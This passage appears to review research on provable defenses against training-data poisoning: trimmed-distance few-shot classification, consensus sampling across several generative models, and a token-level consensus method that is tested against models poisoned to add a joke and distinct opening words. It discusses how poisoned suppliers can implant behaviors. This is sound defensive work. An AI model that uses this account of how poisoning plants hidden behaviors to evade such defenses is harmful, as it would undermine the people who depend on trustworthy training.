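Some adaptation datasets are too small to split. In *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers that learn a new task from a few labeled examples per class. Their method compares each test image with the examples and with a text description of each class, and discards the largest and smallest distances before averaging. This bounds how far a limited number of poisoned examples can shift the average. On the Tiered-ImageNet photographs, the method certified 92% of predictions as correct with three poisoned examples, compared with 70% for an earlier method that used no text. It also did better than DPA. The method needs a fixed list of classes, so it does not work for free text.

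*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proves a guarantee for generated text that does not require a list of harmful phrases. The algorithm picks one of k models at random, generates a complete answer, and computes the probability that each of the k models assigns to it. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. If it rejects R answers in a row, it abstains. For any definition of harmful, the chance that the algorithm outputs a harmful answer is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models.

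Suppose there are five models, s = 3 and R = 10, and the three safest models produce harmful answers once in 10,000 times on average. The combined system then produces them at most once in 1,000 times, even if an attacker controls the other two models. If each model learned from its own part of the data, two poisoned examples could corrupt at most two models, so the bound would still hold. The weakness is that the system can abstain, because even harmless models often give very different probabilities to the same long answer.

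Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, compared consensus sampling with their own method, which checks agreement at every token. They trained a separate model on each supplier's data, assuming that an attacker may corrupt everything a supplier provides. In one test, two suppliers' models had both learned to end responses with a joke, but each had also learned to begin every response with a word the other did not use. Consensus sampling abstained on every request, while the token-level method kept the joke in 305 of 320 responses and never produced either opening word.

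Narang and colleagues then used the combined models to write new training responses and trained a single model on them. That model kept the joke in 301 of 320 responses, again without the opening words. Using only one model to answer each request could remove TPA's delay of up to 150 seconds, but the method has no certificate, and a single model has no vote margin from which to calculate one.

A certificate could in principle carry over to the single model. If the ensemble's votes proved that r poisoned examples could not change any of the new training responses, and the prompts came from a trusted source, the single model would learn from the same data with or without the attack. Everything it wrote would therefore be certified with no extra computation. But the certificate would cover only as many poisoned examples as the least stable token in the whole training set could withstand, and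 in the alignment experiments even a single changed example could usually alter a reply within its first ten tokens.
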